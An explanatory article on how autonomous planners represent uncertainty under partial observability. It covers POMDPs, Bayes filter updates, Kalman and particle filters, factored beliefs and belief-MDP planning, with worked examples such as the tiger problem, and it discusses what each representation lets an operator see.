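# How autonomous planners represent uncertainty and show it to their operators

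## Deciding when the state of the world is hidden

An autonomous planner is a program that chooses a series of actions for a machine or another piece of software without a person picking each one. It rarely has complete information about its surroundings, because sensors misread some things and miss others, and relevant facts may be out of range. Planning under partial observability is the branch of artificial intelligence and control engineering that studies this problem. Its standard model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), represents the planner's information as a probability distribution over the possible states of the world and derives actions from that distribution. Many working systems keep no such distribution. This matters to the operator, the person who supervises the system, because an operator can read a distribution before the machine acts on it.

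*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the problem with a robot that finds its way around a large office building. The robot has a map, but its movements and sensors are unreliable. When it sets out for the next hallway intersection, it sometimes stays where it is or goes too far, and it sometimes overshoots its turns. To its sensors, a corridor can look like a corner, and a T-junction like an L-junction. After a while the robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth.

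Engineers often track a robot's position with a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate as a normal distribution, with a best guess at the centre and an ellipsoid of error around it. A normal distribution does not fit here because its single peak would have to fall somewhere between floors four and seven, where the robot almost certainly is not.

A robot that is unsure which of two floors it is on can drive on as if it were on the likelier one, or it can spend time looking for a landmark or a sign on the wall. Looking is worth a detour if a left turn leads to the goal on one floor and to a stairwell on the other, but not if the route is the same on both.

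### States, actions and rewards

The problem is simpler when the robot always knows where it is but its movements are still unreliable. It is then a Markov decision process (MDP). The *state* is everything about the world that matters to the decision, in this case the robot's floor, intersection and heading. The *transition model* T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, "drive to the next intersection" might succeed with probability 0.8, leave the robot in place with probability 0.1 and carry it too far with probability 0.1. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the robot reached the current state. This is the Markov property, and it holds only if the designer has included enough information in the state.

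The *reward* R(s, a) is the number the agent can expect to receive immediately for taking action a in state s. The designer uses it to specify what the machine should achieve. The planner maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the second, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no fixed end. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts for about 3.5 now. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the expected discounted sum is also the expected total reward of an agent whose run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step.

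The planner produces a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation. Older AI planning programs produced a fixed sequence of steps, which fails the first time the robot overshoots a turn.

### Adding observations

A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state and receives an observation instead. It has six components:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A;
- the transition model T(s, a, s′);
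- the reward function R(s, a);
- a set of possible observations Ω;
- the observation model O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′.

The observation model includes the action because different actions produce different evidence. A robot learns more by stopping to read a sign than by driving past it. A POMDP has no separate class of actions for gathering information. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this an advantage because every action generally changes both the world and what the agent knows. For example, stopping to ask for directions also delays the robot, and if it drives on instead, it may learn from a collision that the corridor is a dead end.

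*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) traces partial observability to two sources. Different states may give the same reading because the sensor covers only the immediate surroundings, and the same state may give different readings because the sensor is noisy. The observation model can express both. If a noisy sensor is right 80% of the time, the model assigns the correct reading a probability of 0.8 in each of two states. If the agent cannot tell two states apart, the model assigns the same reading a probability of 1 in both.

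An agent that cannot see the state needs memory, and a two-state example in Spaan's chapter shows how much it can lose without it. In each state, one action moves the agent to the other state and gives a reward of r, while the other action leaves it in place and gives −r. The two actions swap roles between the states, which look identical to the agent. With r = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, Spaan's formulas give a total discounted reward of 10 for an agent that can see the state. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same action gets at most −8, because it can be rewarded only on the first step and is penalized on every later one. Choosing at random gives 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action and alternates gets at least 8.

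### Belief

An agent could remember its full *history* of actions and observations, but the history grows for as long as the agent runs. The agent can instead keep a *belief* b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state s, with the probabilities summing to 1. The lost robot's belief might be 0.48 for the fourth-floor corner, 0.47 for the seventh and 0.05 for the fifth. After each step, the agent uses Bayes' rule to compute its next belief from the old belief, the last action and the new observation.

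The belief is a *sufficient statistic* for the history, meaning that an agent with a correctly computed belief could not learn anything more about the present state, or raise its expected reward, by going back over its past. But the belief is computed from the transition and observation models, so errors in those models carry over into the belief.

Storing only the most probable state would take less memory and computation, and it is sometimes good enough, but it discards how probable that state is. A robot that assigns 0.48 to one state and 0.47 to another has the same best guess as a robot that assigns 0.98 to the first state, but only the less certain robot has much reason to look for a sign.

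### From operations research to AI

The idea of replacing a history with a probability distribution comes from 1960s control theory. Spaan credits it to Stratonovich, Dynkin and Åström. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, attributes the first explicit POMDP model to Drake and places the work of Åström and Aoki at about the same time as the first general proof that the distribution is sufficient. The usual reference is Åström (1965), *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, which followed his 1964 technical paper for IBM's Nordic Laboratory.

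Operations researchers, who study how to run factories and organisations efficiently, then adopted the model. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, illustrated it with the maintenance of a machine whose internal condition the controller cannot see. The controller sees only outputs that are probabilistically related to that condition. Inspection would provide more information, but in problems of this type it means stopping the machine and losing production. Smallwood and Sondik also outlined an algorithm for calculating the best policy when a finite number of decisions remain, and Monahan credits Sondik with being the first to deal with the computational difficulties. By 1982 Monahan could fit problems in quality control and internal auditing into the same framework. He compares its setting to that of a frog that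 jumps between lily pads in fog and is no longer sure which pad it is on.

AI researchers had been approaching ignorance differently. Some used logics of knowledge, in which a program can reason about what it does and does not know, but these generally assumed that the effects of actions are certain. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) brought the POMDP from operations research to an AI audience. A longer 1998 paper by the same three explains what probabilities add. CNLP, a planner of the time, could mark a proposition only as true, false or unknown. An agent that is fairly sure of the combination to a lock might sensibly try it before looking it up, but CNLP had no way to represent "fairly sure".

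### The tiger problem

The 1994 paper also describes a small puzzle adapted from an older one, and the 1998 paper gives it exact rewards. An agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a large reward is behind the other. The agent can open either door or listen first. Listening carries a small penalty, and what the agent hears is sometimes wrong.

| Action | Reward if the tiger is on the left | Reward if the tiger is on the right | Observation | Effect on the state |
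|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | −1 | Tiger heard on the correct side with probability 0.85, on the wrong side with 0.15 | None |
| Open left door | −100 | +10 | Either sound with probability 0.5 | Tiger goes behind a random door |
| Open right door | +10 | −100 | Either sound with probability 0.5 | Tiger goes behind a random door |

The problem has two states, three actions and two observations. An agent with no information assigns a probability of 0.5 to the tiger being behind each door. It may listen as often as it likes, but each attempt reduces its total reward by 1. Each observation is a new random draw, so the agent may hear the tiger on the left and then on the right. Opening a door restarts the problem, and what the agent learned about the tiger's old position is no longer useful. Listening doesn't change the state and is useful only because it helps the agent choose a door,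 so the agent has to decide how much to listen before opening one.

### What can be uncertain

An agent can be uncertain about the effects of its actions, the present state, the model, and the objective. The tiger problem includes the first two. The effects are uncertain because opening a door moves the tiger to a random place, and the transition model represents this randomness. The state is uncertain because the agent does not know which door hides the tiger now, and the belief represents this uncertainty.

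The standard POMDP does not represent uncertainty about the model, such as doubt over whether listening really is right 85% of the time. Monahan states that the decision maker knows every element of the process except the current state. Kaelbling and colleagues also start from a complete and correct model of the world.

*Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses a car to distinguish randomness from ignorance about the model. If a driver applies the same force to the accelerator many times, the car will not reach exactly the same speed each time. This variability is *aleatoric*, and probabilities describe it well. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and better measurements would reduce it. Without information about which masses are more likely, Badings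 and colleagues see no logical justification for assigning a probability to how the car will behave. The lost robot does not fit neatly into either category, because its sensor noise is aleatoric but its uncertainty about which floor it is on disappears once it finds a sign it can trust.

A standard POMDP agent takes its reward function as given, so it does not represent uncertainty about the objective, even when its designer should be unsure of it. In the tiger problem, that uncertainty would be about whether −100 is the right penalty for meeting the tiger, or whether the operator wants the reward at all.

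A designer can move some of this doubt inside the model. Badings and colleagues note that when the true model is one of a finite set of candidates, adding a hidden variable that identifies it produces an ordinary POMDP. If the tiger agent's hearing might be right either 85% or 65% of the time, the two states become four, one for each combination of door and hearing accuracy. The same method works for two possible reward functions, but it covers only the candidates that the designer thought to list. When the objective is uncertain, the agent also needs observations that bear on what the operator wants, such as the operator's answers to questions, or its belief about the objective will never change.

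### Explicit and implicit beliefs

A belief is *explicit* when the system stores it as a separate object that people or other programs can read. It is *implicit* when information about the hidden state influences the system's actions but the system contains no readable distribution. An example from Cassandra and colleagues shows that the same task can be done either way.

Four cells stand in a row, numbered 0 to 3, with the goal in cell 2. The agent moves left or right, its moves always work unless a wall blocks them, and it can tell only whether it is at the goal. It starts with equal probability in cell 0, 1 or 3. An agent with an explicit belief stores a probability for each cell, at first (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). It moves right and does not find the goal. It would have reached the goal from cell 1, so it is now either in cell 1, having started in cell 0, or still in cell 3, against the right-hand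 wall. The belief becomes (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). It moves right again, still does not find the goal, and the belief becomes (0, 0, 0, 1). The agent now knows it is in cell 3, and one step left takes it to the goal.

The alternative is a policy graph, a small diagram in which each node holds an action and each observation determines the next node. For this task the graph amounts to "right, right, left, stopping at the goal", and it produces the same moves as the explicit belief. At the third node the agent goes left because cell 3 is the only possibility remaining, but its memory holds no probability for cell 3. The planner worked that out beforehand and stored only the resulting action. Updating a belief and looking up the best action at every step can take a lot of computation, while an agent following a policy graph only has to keep track of its current node.

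In the row of cells, an engineer could recover most of what the graph leaves out by writing the matching belief beside each node, but often this is impossible. Cassandra and colleagues also give a four-by-four grid in which every cell looks the same except the goal, in the lower right corner. The best policy graph has two nodes, which alternate between moving down and moving right. The agent's belief is different each time it returns to the "down" node, so an engineer can infer very little from the node about where the agent is. Recurrent neural networks, which Badings and colleagues list among the ways to represent a POMDP policy, store their memory as arrays of numbers that are not even labelled with actions.

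An explicit belief lets the operator see the robot's uncertainty before it acts. Suppose the office robot is about to take a route that is right for the fourth floor and wrong for the seventh. If it keeps an explicit belief, the operator can see before it moves that the two floors have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.47. The operator can then tell the robot which floor it is on, send it to find a sign, or let it go because a wrong turn would do little harm. If the robot runs on a policy graph, the operator sees only the next action and a node label, and may not learn that the robot was uncertain until it arrives in the wrong place.

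An explicit belief can still be wrong. A robot with a bad observation model can report a 0.95 probability that it is on the fourth floor, just as a robot with a good model can. But the report is specific enough that an operator who has just watched the robot leave the lift on the seventh floor can reject it before the robot moves.

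## How a belief is updated and stored

The Bayes filter is the standard procedure for revising an explicit belief. In the prediction step, the planner computes which states its action may have led to. In the correction step, it raises the probability of the states that fit the new observation and lowers the rest. A person can do both steps with a calculator for a small problem, but larger problems require the designer to store the belief in a more compact form, and each form can fail in different ways.

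### Prediction and correction

Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. It needs the probability of each possible new state s′, which Bayes' rule gives as

Pr(s′ | o, a, b) = Pr(o | s′, a, b) × Pr(s′ | a, b) / Pr(o | a, b).

The assumptions of a POMDP simplify both factors in the numerator. Given the new state and the action, the old belief has no further bearing on the observation, so Pr(o | s′, a, b) is simply the observation model O(s′, a, o). The other factor, Pr(s′ | a, b), is the prediction. The agent may have reached s′ from any earlier state s, so it adds up all the routes:

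b̄(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

Here T is the transition model and b(s) is the old probability of state s. The result b̄ is the predicted belief, which the agent holds after acting and before looking. The correction step multiplies it by the observation model and rescales:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) / Pr(o | a, b).

The divisor is the sum of O(s′, a, o) b̄(s′) over all new states, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It is also the probability the agent would have given this observation in advance. A very small value is a warning that the observation fits badly with the belief, the model or both.

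Prediction generally shifts the belief and spreads it out, because random disturbances affect the world (Arulampalam, Maskell and colleagues, 2002, *A Tutorial on Particle Filters for Online Nonlinear/Non-Gaussian Bayesian Tracking*). Correction usually narrows it again.

### The tiger and the corridor

In the tiger problem, listening leaves the tiger where it is, so the prediction step changes nothing and only the correction matters. The agent starts at 0.50 for each door and hears the tiger on the left. Since listening is right 85% of the time, the new probability of "left" is

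0.85 × 0.50 / (0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.50) = 0.85.

A second sound from the left gives a belief of 0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), or about 0.970. If the second sound comes from the right, the two cancel and the agent's belief returns to 0.50.

Prediction matters in the row of four cells from the previous section, with the goal in cell 2. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. The agent starts with the same belief as before, tries to move right twice and does not see the goal either time.

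| Stage | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 (goal) | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction for first move right | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Correction: no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Prediction for second move right | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Correction: no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The first prediction for the goal cell is 0.9 × 0.333 for a successful move from cell 1, plus 0.1 × 0.333 for a failed move from cell 3. Since the agent does not see the goal, the correction sets that cell's probability to zero and divides the others by the 0.667 that remains. When every move worked, the agent was certain after two moves that it was in cell 3. Here, the probability of cell 3 is only 0.736 after two moves, and the agent can never rule out the other two cells as long as it doesn't see the goal.

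### Leaving out the prediction step

An agent that skipped prediction in the corridor would learn nothing about its position. "No goal" is equally likely in cells 0, 1 and 3, so correction alone would leave the belief at one third each, however often the agent moved. To narrow down its position, the agent has to take into account that it moved right and still did not find the goal. If it did reach the goal, the update would fail. The belief would still give cell 2 a probability of zero, so the probability of seeing the goal, which is the divisor in the update, would also be zero.

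In the tiger problem, skipping the prediction step does no harm until the agent opens a door. Suppose the agent has heard the tiger twice on the left, opens the right-hand door and collects its reward. The tiger is then placed behind a random door, and the prediction step should reset the belief to 0.50. Without that step, the belief that the tiger is on the left stays at 0.970, and the agent opens the right-hand door again because it calculates an expected reward of about +6.7, when the true expected reward is −45.

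Leaving out the prediction step sometimes causes an error small enough to escape notice. An exercise in *Beliefs*, a chapter of the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022), describes an aircraft monitor that starts with a 0.05 probability of a malfunction. A healthy aircraft that keeps flying has a 5% chance of developing a malfunction in each step. The warning light comes on in 70% of cases with a malfunction and 1% of cases without. After one step and one warning, a filter that includes prediction gives a malfunction probability of 0.883. A filter without prediction gives 0.787, which looks just as reasonable on a display but ignores the chance that the malfunction developed during that step.

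### Why the belief can replace the history

The belief is a sufficient statistic because the past can affect the future only through the present state. Write h for the agent's history. The expected reward for action a is then Σₛ R(s, a) Pr(s | h), and the probability of observing o next is

Σₛ′ O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) Pr(s | h).

The history enters both expressions only as Pr(s | h), which is the belief b(s). The next belief depends only on b, a and o, so the same argument applies at every later step. In the tiger problem, one agent may have heard left twice, while another heard left, right, left, left. Both assign probability 0.970 to the tiger being on the left, and neither would choose better by remembering the sequence it heard.

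This holds only if the transition model, the observation model and the starting belief are correct. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) therefore labels each belief with the model θ that produced it and uses "true belief" only for the one computed with the true model. If the agent's hearing might be less than 85% accurate, the two tiger histories are no longer equivalent, because the contradictory sound in one of them is evidence of poor hearing. A belief about the doors alone discards that evidence.

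Kochenderfer and colleagues warn that a strong initial belief in the wrong place can give poor estimates even after many observations. When the agent has little information, they recommend spreading the initial belief widely or waiting for an informative observation, such as sighting a known landmark, before setting it.

### Forms of storage

An explicit belief is useful to engineers as well as to the agent. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe et al., 2026) points out that a team can replace a sensor or an estimation algorithm without changing the policy, as long as the policy still receives a belief. After an accident, investigators can check whether the belief did not match the true state or the policy chose badly from a good belief.

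The proof of sufficiency applies only to the exact belief, which few systems have enough memory to store. The table compares five ways of storing a belief by size and by the computation each update needs.

| Form | What the system stores | Work per update |
|---|---|---|
| Probability vector over n states | n probabilities | Up to n² multiplications, fewer if each state leads to only a few others |
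| Gaussian over d quantities | d means and d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances | Grows roughly as d³ |
| N particles | N sample states, often with weights | N simulated moves and N likelihoods |
| Factored belief over k independent yes-or-no facts | k probabilities | Grows as k, more if actions or observations link the facts |
| Set of possible states, out of n | Up to n yes-or-no marks | Up to n² checks of what is possible |

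### Probability vectors

A vector with one number per state can express any belief over a finite set of states, and the Bayes filter updates it exactly. The tiger and corridor beliefs are both vectors of this kind. The difficulty is that the number of states can be very large. A building with 10 floors, 100 intersections per floor and four headings has 4,000 states, and one update may take up to 16 million multiplications. If the robot must also track whether each of 20 doors is open, the number of states rises to about 4.2 billion.

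Position and speed are continuous, so a vector can store a belief about them only if the designer first divides them into a grid of cells. Arulampalam and colleagues note that the cells must be small enough to approximate the continuous quantities, that the computation required grows steeply with each added dimension, and that the designer has to fix the grid before knowing where fine detail will be useful.

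The vector fails when an observation arrives that the model rules out, because every product in the correction step is then zero and the products can't be rescaled. The code in the chapter by Kochenderfer and colleagues handles this by giving every state the same probability. They advise designers not to assign zero probability to any observation, in case the model is wrong. In a system that resets this way, a single reading that the designer thought impossible could make the belief shown to an operator jump from near certainty about one floor to an even spread over the whole building, even if the robot hasn't moved.

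### Gaussians and the Kalman filter

A Gaussian, or normal distribution, needs only a mean and a variance for a single quantity. The Kalman filter updates these two numbers directly. Take a robot in a corridor whose distance from the lift has mean m and variance v. It drives a distance a, wheel slip adds a variance q, and a range sensor with error variance r then gives the reading o. Prediction gives

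m̄ = m + a and v̄ = v + q,

and correction gives

K = v̄ / (v̄ + r), m′ = m̄ + K(o − m̄) and v′ = (1 − K) v̄.

K is the Kalman gain, the fraction of the gap between the prediction and the sensor reading that the filter adds to the prediction. If the belief has mean m = 10 metres and variance v = 4, a move of 2 metres that adds variance q = 1 gives a prediction of 12 metres with variance 5. If the sensor then reads 13 metres with noise variance r = 5, the gain is 0.5, and the new belief is 12.5 metres with variance 2.5. To track several quantities at once, the filter uses vectors and matrices instead of single numbers, and the covariances describe how the errors in different quantities vary together.

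The Kalman filter is exact if each state is a linear function of the previous state, each reading is a linear function of the current state, and both include Gaussian noise of known size. Arulampalam and colleagues note that no algorithm can do better under these assumptions, but they call the assumptions highly restrictive.

The formula for v′ does not contain the reading o. If the sensor in the example had read 30 metres instead of 13, the mean would have moved to 21 metres, but the variance would still be 2.5. An operator who looks only at the error ellipse on a map can't tell that the reading was far from the expected value. The gap o − m̄ does show this, so it is also worth displaying or monitoring.

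A belief can also become overconfident while the vehicle stands still. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a car whose filter keeps running at a red light until the belief is extremely confident about one location. In the numerical example, a stationary robot that started with variance 5 and took 99 readings would end with variance 0.05, a standard deviation of about 22 centimetres. That precision is justified if the reading errors are independent. If the sensor is consistently a metre off, the filter settles on the wrong location with the same confidence. The textbook's remedy is to set a minimum variance.

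Most real systems are not linear. The extended Kalman filter replaces each curved function with a straight-line approximation around the current estimate. The unscented Kalman filter passes a small set of chosen points through the true function and fits a new Gaussian to the results. Both still store a single peak, which does not suit the lost robot's belief. That belief has a mean of floor 5.46 and a standard deviation of about 1.5 floors, but a Gaussian with those values, rounded to the nearest floor, assigns very different probabilities to the floors.

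| Floor | Robot's belief | Gaussian with the same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or below | 0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 8 or above | 0 | 0.08 |

The Gaussian puts half its probability on the fifth and sixth floors, although the robot has all but excluded the fifth and the sixth is impossible. Its mean and variance are correct, but they don't show that there are two places to check. Gupta and colleagues make the same point about planning, noting that a single-peaked belief and a symmetric two-peaked one can have similar means and variances but require entirely different ways of gathering information.

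*Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation* (Gordon, Salmond and Smith, 1993) describes a simulation in which a sensor responds only to the square of the quantity being tracked, so +10 and −10 give the same reading apart from noise. Over 50 steps, the extended Kalman filter's 95% region contained the true value only about 30% of the time. Arulampalam and colleagues later ran the same problem and found that the filter's estimate tended to fall on the wrong peak of the probability distribution or between the two peaks. The filter was at times highly overconfident, and they concluded that such errors are very difficult to detect automatically while the system is running.

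This test problem is severely nonlinear, so it shouldn't rule out the extended Kalman filter for other problems. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe the filter as fast and say that it performs well on a variety of real-world problems. It is a reasonable choice when the designer has good grounds for expecting the belief to have one peak, which is not the case for a robot that could be on either of two floors.

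### Particle filters

A particle filter stores the belief as a collection of sample states, each a complete guess about the world. If 480 of 1,000 equally weighted particles are on the fourth floor, the belief gives that floor a probability of 0.48. Gordon and colleagues proposed the method under the name "bootstrap filter". It works as follows:

1. Draw N particles at random from the starting belief.
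2. After an action, move every particle by sampling a next state from the transition model, so that each gets its own random disturbance.
3. After an observation, give every particle a weight equal to the probability of that observation in the particle's state, and divide the weights by their total.
4. Draw N new particles from the old ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights.
5. Return to step 2.

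Step 2 is prediction, and steps 3 and 4 are correction. The filter can represent a belief of almost any shape without needing a formula for it. Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that measures its distance to radio beacons. With one beacon, the particles form a ring. With two, they show more than one possible location, and the agent needs three to identify its position accurately. On the squared-sensor problem, the true value fell outside the 95% region of Gordon and colleagues' 500-particle filter at only a couple of time steps.

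No general rule gives the right number of particles. Gordon and colleagues say it depends on the number of dimensions in the state, how much the predicted belief overlaps with the states that fit the observation, and how many steps the filter has to run. In their second test, the filter tracked a moving target from noisy bearings alone over 24 steps. They used 4,000 particles and still had to modify the basic algorithm, partly by adding a small random jitter to the particles after resampling.

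Particle filters fail when nearly all the weight ends up on one particle. Without step 4, this happens after a few updates, and the computer then spends its time moving particles that barely affect the estimate. Engineers watch for this with the effective sample size, which they estimate as 1/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of particle i. For 1,000 equally weighted particles, it is 1,000. If one particle holds 90% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, it is about 1.2.

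Resampling removes the useless particles but makes many identical copies of the good ones. The random disturbances in step 2 spread the copies out again, but if those disturbances are very small, all the particles can collapse to a single point within a few updates. Arulampalam and colleagues therefore say that a particle filter is not really appropriate for facts that never change. Such facts can include whether a part is broken or which of two maps is right.

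Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate the collapse with a caver who has lost his lantern in a maze and finds his way by touching the walls. When he stops to rest, his particle filter keeps running. He learns nothing new, so his belief should stay the same, but each round of resampling leaves out some locations by chance. A location that has lost all its particles can't regain any while he rests. Eventually all the particles are in one cell, which may not be where he is.

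The same thing could happen to the office robot if it waited beside a lift that looks the same on the fourth and seventh floors. If 100 particles start evenly split between the two floors and are resampled independently at every update, one floor loses its last particle after about 140 updates on average. At ten updates a second, the robot's belief would go from an even split to complete certainty about one floor in about 14 seconds, with no evidence favouring either, and it would be wrong half the time.

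To prevent this loss of variety, designers can resample only when the effective sample size is low, which avoids resampling while the weights are equal. They can also use low-variance resampling, which spaces the draws evenly and so keeps every particle when the weights are equal. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a robot controller that uses this method to reduce the loss. A third option is to inject random particles at every step, but this makes the belief less accurate.

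Adaptive injection adds particles only when the existing ones begin to fit the observations worse than before. It adds none while the caver rests, because every particle still matches the walls he can feel. The filter starts to scatter new particles over the maze only when he walks on and touches a wall that none of his particles predicted. Until then, an operator watching the fit between particles and observations would also see no sign of trouble.

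The share of a belief's particles that fall in a region is a simple estimate of the region's probability, but it can miss rare dangers. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person is behind a door, a set of 1,000 independently drawn particles has about a 90% chance of including no such case. A display that then showed "0%" would mislead the operator. A single figure for overall uncertainty is harder to compute. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) reports that common estimators of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, require computation that grows with the square of the number of particles. This matters most for a planner that uses particles inside its search and needs the figure for many possible futures.

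The planner also has to pass the particles to its policy, the component that chooses the action. A standard neural network expects a list of numbers with a fixed length and order, while a particle set has no order and may vary in size. Some systems pass on only the mean and the spread, which, like a Gaussian, can't show whether the particles form one cluster or two. Gupta and colleagues compared several ways of encoding particles on eight tasks, keeping the filter and the learning algorithm fixed. They found that an encoding from which the belief could be reconstructed well was not necessarily a good input for control. The particles on an operator's screen may therefore contain more information than the policy received. The screen could show two clusters, on the fourth and seventh floors, while the policy acts on an average between them.

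### Factored beliefs

A factored belief splits the state into parts and stores a separate distribution for each. For the 20 doors in the office building, it stores 20 probabilities, whereas a full vector stores one for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of door states. The factored belief loses no information if the doors are independent.

Suppose instead that one electronic lock controls two of the doors, so that both are open or both are locked, each with probability 0.5. The factored belief correctly gives each door a 0.5 probability of being open. But a planner that multiplies these numbers gets 0.25 for a route through both doors, when the true probability is 0.5. When the robot finds the first door open, it should become certain that the second is open too, but the factored belief leaves the second at 0.5. An operator who reads each door's probability separately cannot tell that the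 doors are linked. Even facts that start out independent can become dependent after a single observation that depends on both.

Robots that build a map while finding their own position run into this all the time. If a robot has misjudged its position by a metre, every landmark that it places from there is off by the same metre. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) describes a hybrid that keeps these shared errors. It assumes that the landmarks are independent once the robot's path is known. Leaving out some bookkeeping variables, the belief then splits into

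Pr(path, map | data) = Pr(path | data) × Πₙ Pr(landmark n | path, data),

where Πₙ means that the terms for all the landmarks are multiplied together. The system represents the path with particles. Every particle carries one possible path, an extended Kalman filter for the geometry of each landmark, and a probability for a yes-or-no attribute of each landmark. "Rao-Blackwellized" refers to this mixture of sampling and exact formulas.

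With 100 particles and 50 landmarks, the system stores 5,000 small Kalman filters, but these require much less computation than one large filter that tracks every pair of landmarks. Differences between particles represent uncertainty about a shift in the whole map. This works only while the particles stay varied. If resampling leaves a single path, the belief no longer includes that uncertainty, and the map looks more certain than it is.

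### Sets of possible states

The simplest form of belief is a list of the states that the agent cannot rule out. The agent updates this list in the same two steps as the Bayes filter, but tracks only which states are possible, not how probable each one is. The prediction step collects every state that the action could reach from any state on the list, and the correction step deletes those that could not have produced the observation.

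In conformant planning, the program uses such a list to look for one fixed sequence of actions that works from every listed state without any observations. In the corridor with reliable moves, "right, right, right, left" ends at the goal from any starting cell, if the agent may pass over the goal on the way. Contingent planning also allows the plan to branch on what the agent sees. Kaelbling and colleagues describe planners of this type that prepare for every contingency, so the plan is guaranteed to reach the goal. This guarantee only requires the designer to be right about what is possible, which is often easier to establish than how probable it is.

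An agent that stores only a list of possible states cannot use evidence that makes a state unlikely but does not rule it out. In the corridor with unreliable moves, the list starts as cells 0, 1 and 3. It grows to all four cells after a move to the right, then returns to 0, 1 and 3 when the agent does not see the goal. The list never gets shorter than that, although the probability of cell 3 reaches 0.736 after two moves. In the tiger problem, the agent can hear either sound whichever door the tiger is behind, so the list still contains both doors after two sounds from the left, and would after twenty. No plan for opening a door can then be guaranteed to avoid the tiger, so a planner that requires a guarantee will keep listening forever.

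A planner can also combine sets with factoring and mark each fact as true, false or unknown, as CNLP does. This takes very little memory, but it loses both the likelihoods and the links between facts. The two doors on the shared lock are each marked "unknown", with no record that their states are linked. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the scheme cannot represent certain kinds of correlated uncertainty. An operator can easily read a list such as "fourth or seventh floor", and it may be exactly right. But the list is the same whether the odds are even or fifty to one, and the operator may need to know the odds before deciding whether to send the robot to look for a sign.

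## How a planner chooses actions from a belief

A robot that assigns a probability of 0.48 to being on the fourth floor and 0.47 to the seventh still has to decide whether to drive on or look for a sign. To choose, it has to work out the reward each action would bring and how the action would change its belief, because the next decision starts from the new belief. Planners can calculate this exactly for small cases such as the tiger problem. For larger problems, they consider only a sample of the beliefs the agent might reach. Sampling has extended planning from problems with fewer than 30 states to problems with about 10⁵⁶.

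### The belief as a state

A POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP if the planner treats the belief itself as the state. The robot doesn't know which floor it is on, but it always knows its own belief, so nothing in the new problem is hidden. Kaelbling and colleagues call this problem the belief MDP. It has the same actions as the original, and the reward for action a in belief b is the average of the state rewards, weighted by their probabilities:

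ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a).

The next belief is uncertain only because the agent can't know in advance what it will observe. After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, the Bayes filter gives a single new belief, τ(b, a, o). The probability of that observation is Pr(o | a, b), the divisor in the filter's correction step.

Let V\*(b) be the highest expected discounted reward that the agent can earn from belief b onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

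V\*(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V\*(τ(b, a, o)) ].

The expression in brackets is the Q-value of action a, the expected reward for taking a now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. The planner picks the action with the highest Q-value. The gap between the two highest Q-values is also useful to an operator because it measures how much the choice matters, which the operator can't tell from the belief alone.

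The equation is hard to solve because there are infinitely many beliefs, even with only two states. A planner can't fill in a table with one value per belief.

### The tiger with one or two steps left

The tiger problem shows how the calculation works. Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left, and suppose that the agent has only one action left. Opening the right-hand door is worth

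10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100,

and listening is worth −1 whatever the belief. The two are equal at p = 0.90. The agent should therefore open the right-hand door above 0.90, open the left-hand door below 0.10, and listen in between. After one sound from the left, p is 0.85 and opening is worth −6.5. After two it is 0.970 and opening is worth +6.7.

If the agent has two actions left, it can start by opening a door or listening. The table gives the expected total for each choice without discounting, assuming that the agent then chooses the best last action. "Open" means opening the right-hand door.

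| Probability that the tiger is on the left | Open, one action left | Listen, one action left | Open first, two actions left | Listen first, two actions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −45 | −1 | −46 | −2 |
| 0.85 | −6.5 | −1 | −7.5 | +3.7 |
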